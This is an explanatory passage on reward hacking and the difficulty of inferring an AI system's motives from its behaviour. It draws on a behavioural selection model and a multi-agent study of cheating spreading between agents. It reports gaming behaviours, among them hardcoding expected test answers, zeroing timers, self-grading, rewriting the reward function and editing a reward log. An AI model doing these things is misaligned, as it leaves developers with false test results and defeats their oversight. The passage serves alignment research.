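Training can only reward what a system does, so it can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* builds a general account on this point. In one of its examples, a programming agent earns reward by passing tests and by writing code that a scoring model rates highly. An agent that wants reward will do both, and so will a schemer that wants power after training. An agent with several narrower motives, such as passing correct tests, passing faulty tests and writing code that looks good to the scoring model, will also do both. If those motives are in the right proportions, it earns as much reward as the others without wanting reward.

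The same ambiguity affects nearly every behaviour described above:

| Behaviour | Where it acts on the chain | Motives or causes that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the expected answers into a program | Evaluation | A wish to pass, a wish for reward, or a habit |
| Setting a timer to zero | What the evaluator sees | Any of these, or an overly literal reading of the task |
| Siding with the grader against the developer | Evaluation | A wish for approval, or a plan that requires approval |
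| Giving one's own work full marks | Evaluation and reward, which are here the same | A habit, a wish for reward, or overconfidence |
| Resetting artificial needs | What the reward function reads | Failure to learn anything better |
| Rewriting the reward function | The rule that produces the reward | A wish for reward, or an extension of learned gaming |

Some cheating may come from seeing other agents cheat rather than from the cheater's own training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, based on six leading models, that could see one another's work. When the agents knew that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's attempt. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. This looks like reward-seeking, since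 the agents had just learned what the evaluator would accept. However, most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", although an agent that cared only about acceptance would have had good reason to try something else. Imitation seems to explain part of the effect. The habit also carried over to new tasks. When given a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record.

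Researchers can tell whether a system pursues the task or the signal only in situations where the two motives lead to different actions, and ordinary training may never provide any. *The behavioral selection model* describes a hypothetical agent that wants a high number in the log file where its rewards are recorded. As long as the agent can't edit the file, the best way to raise the number is to write programs that pass the tests, so training strengthens this motive just as it would strengthen a wish to write good programs. If the agent later gains access to the file, it can change the number directly and no longer has a reason to write programs.
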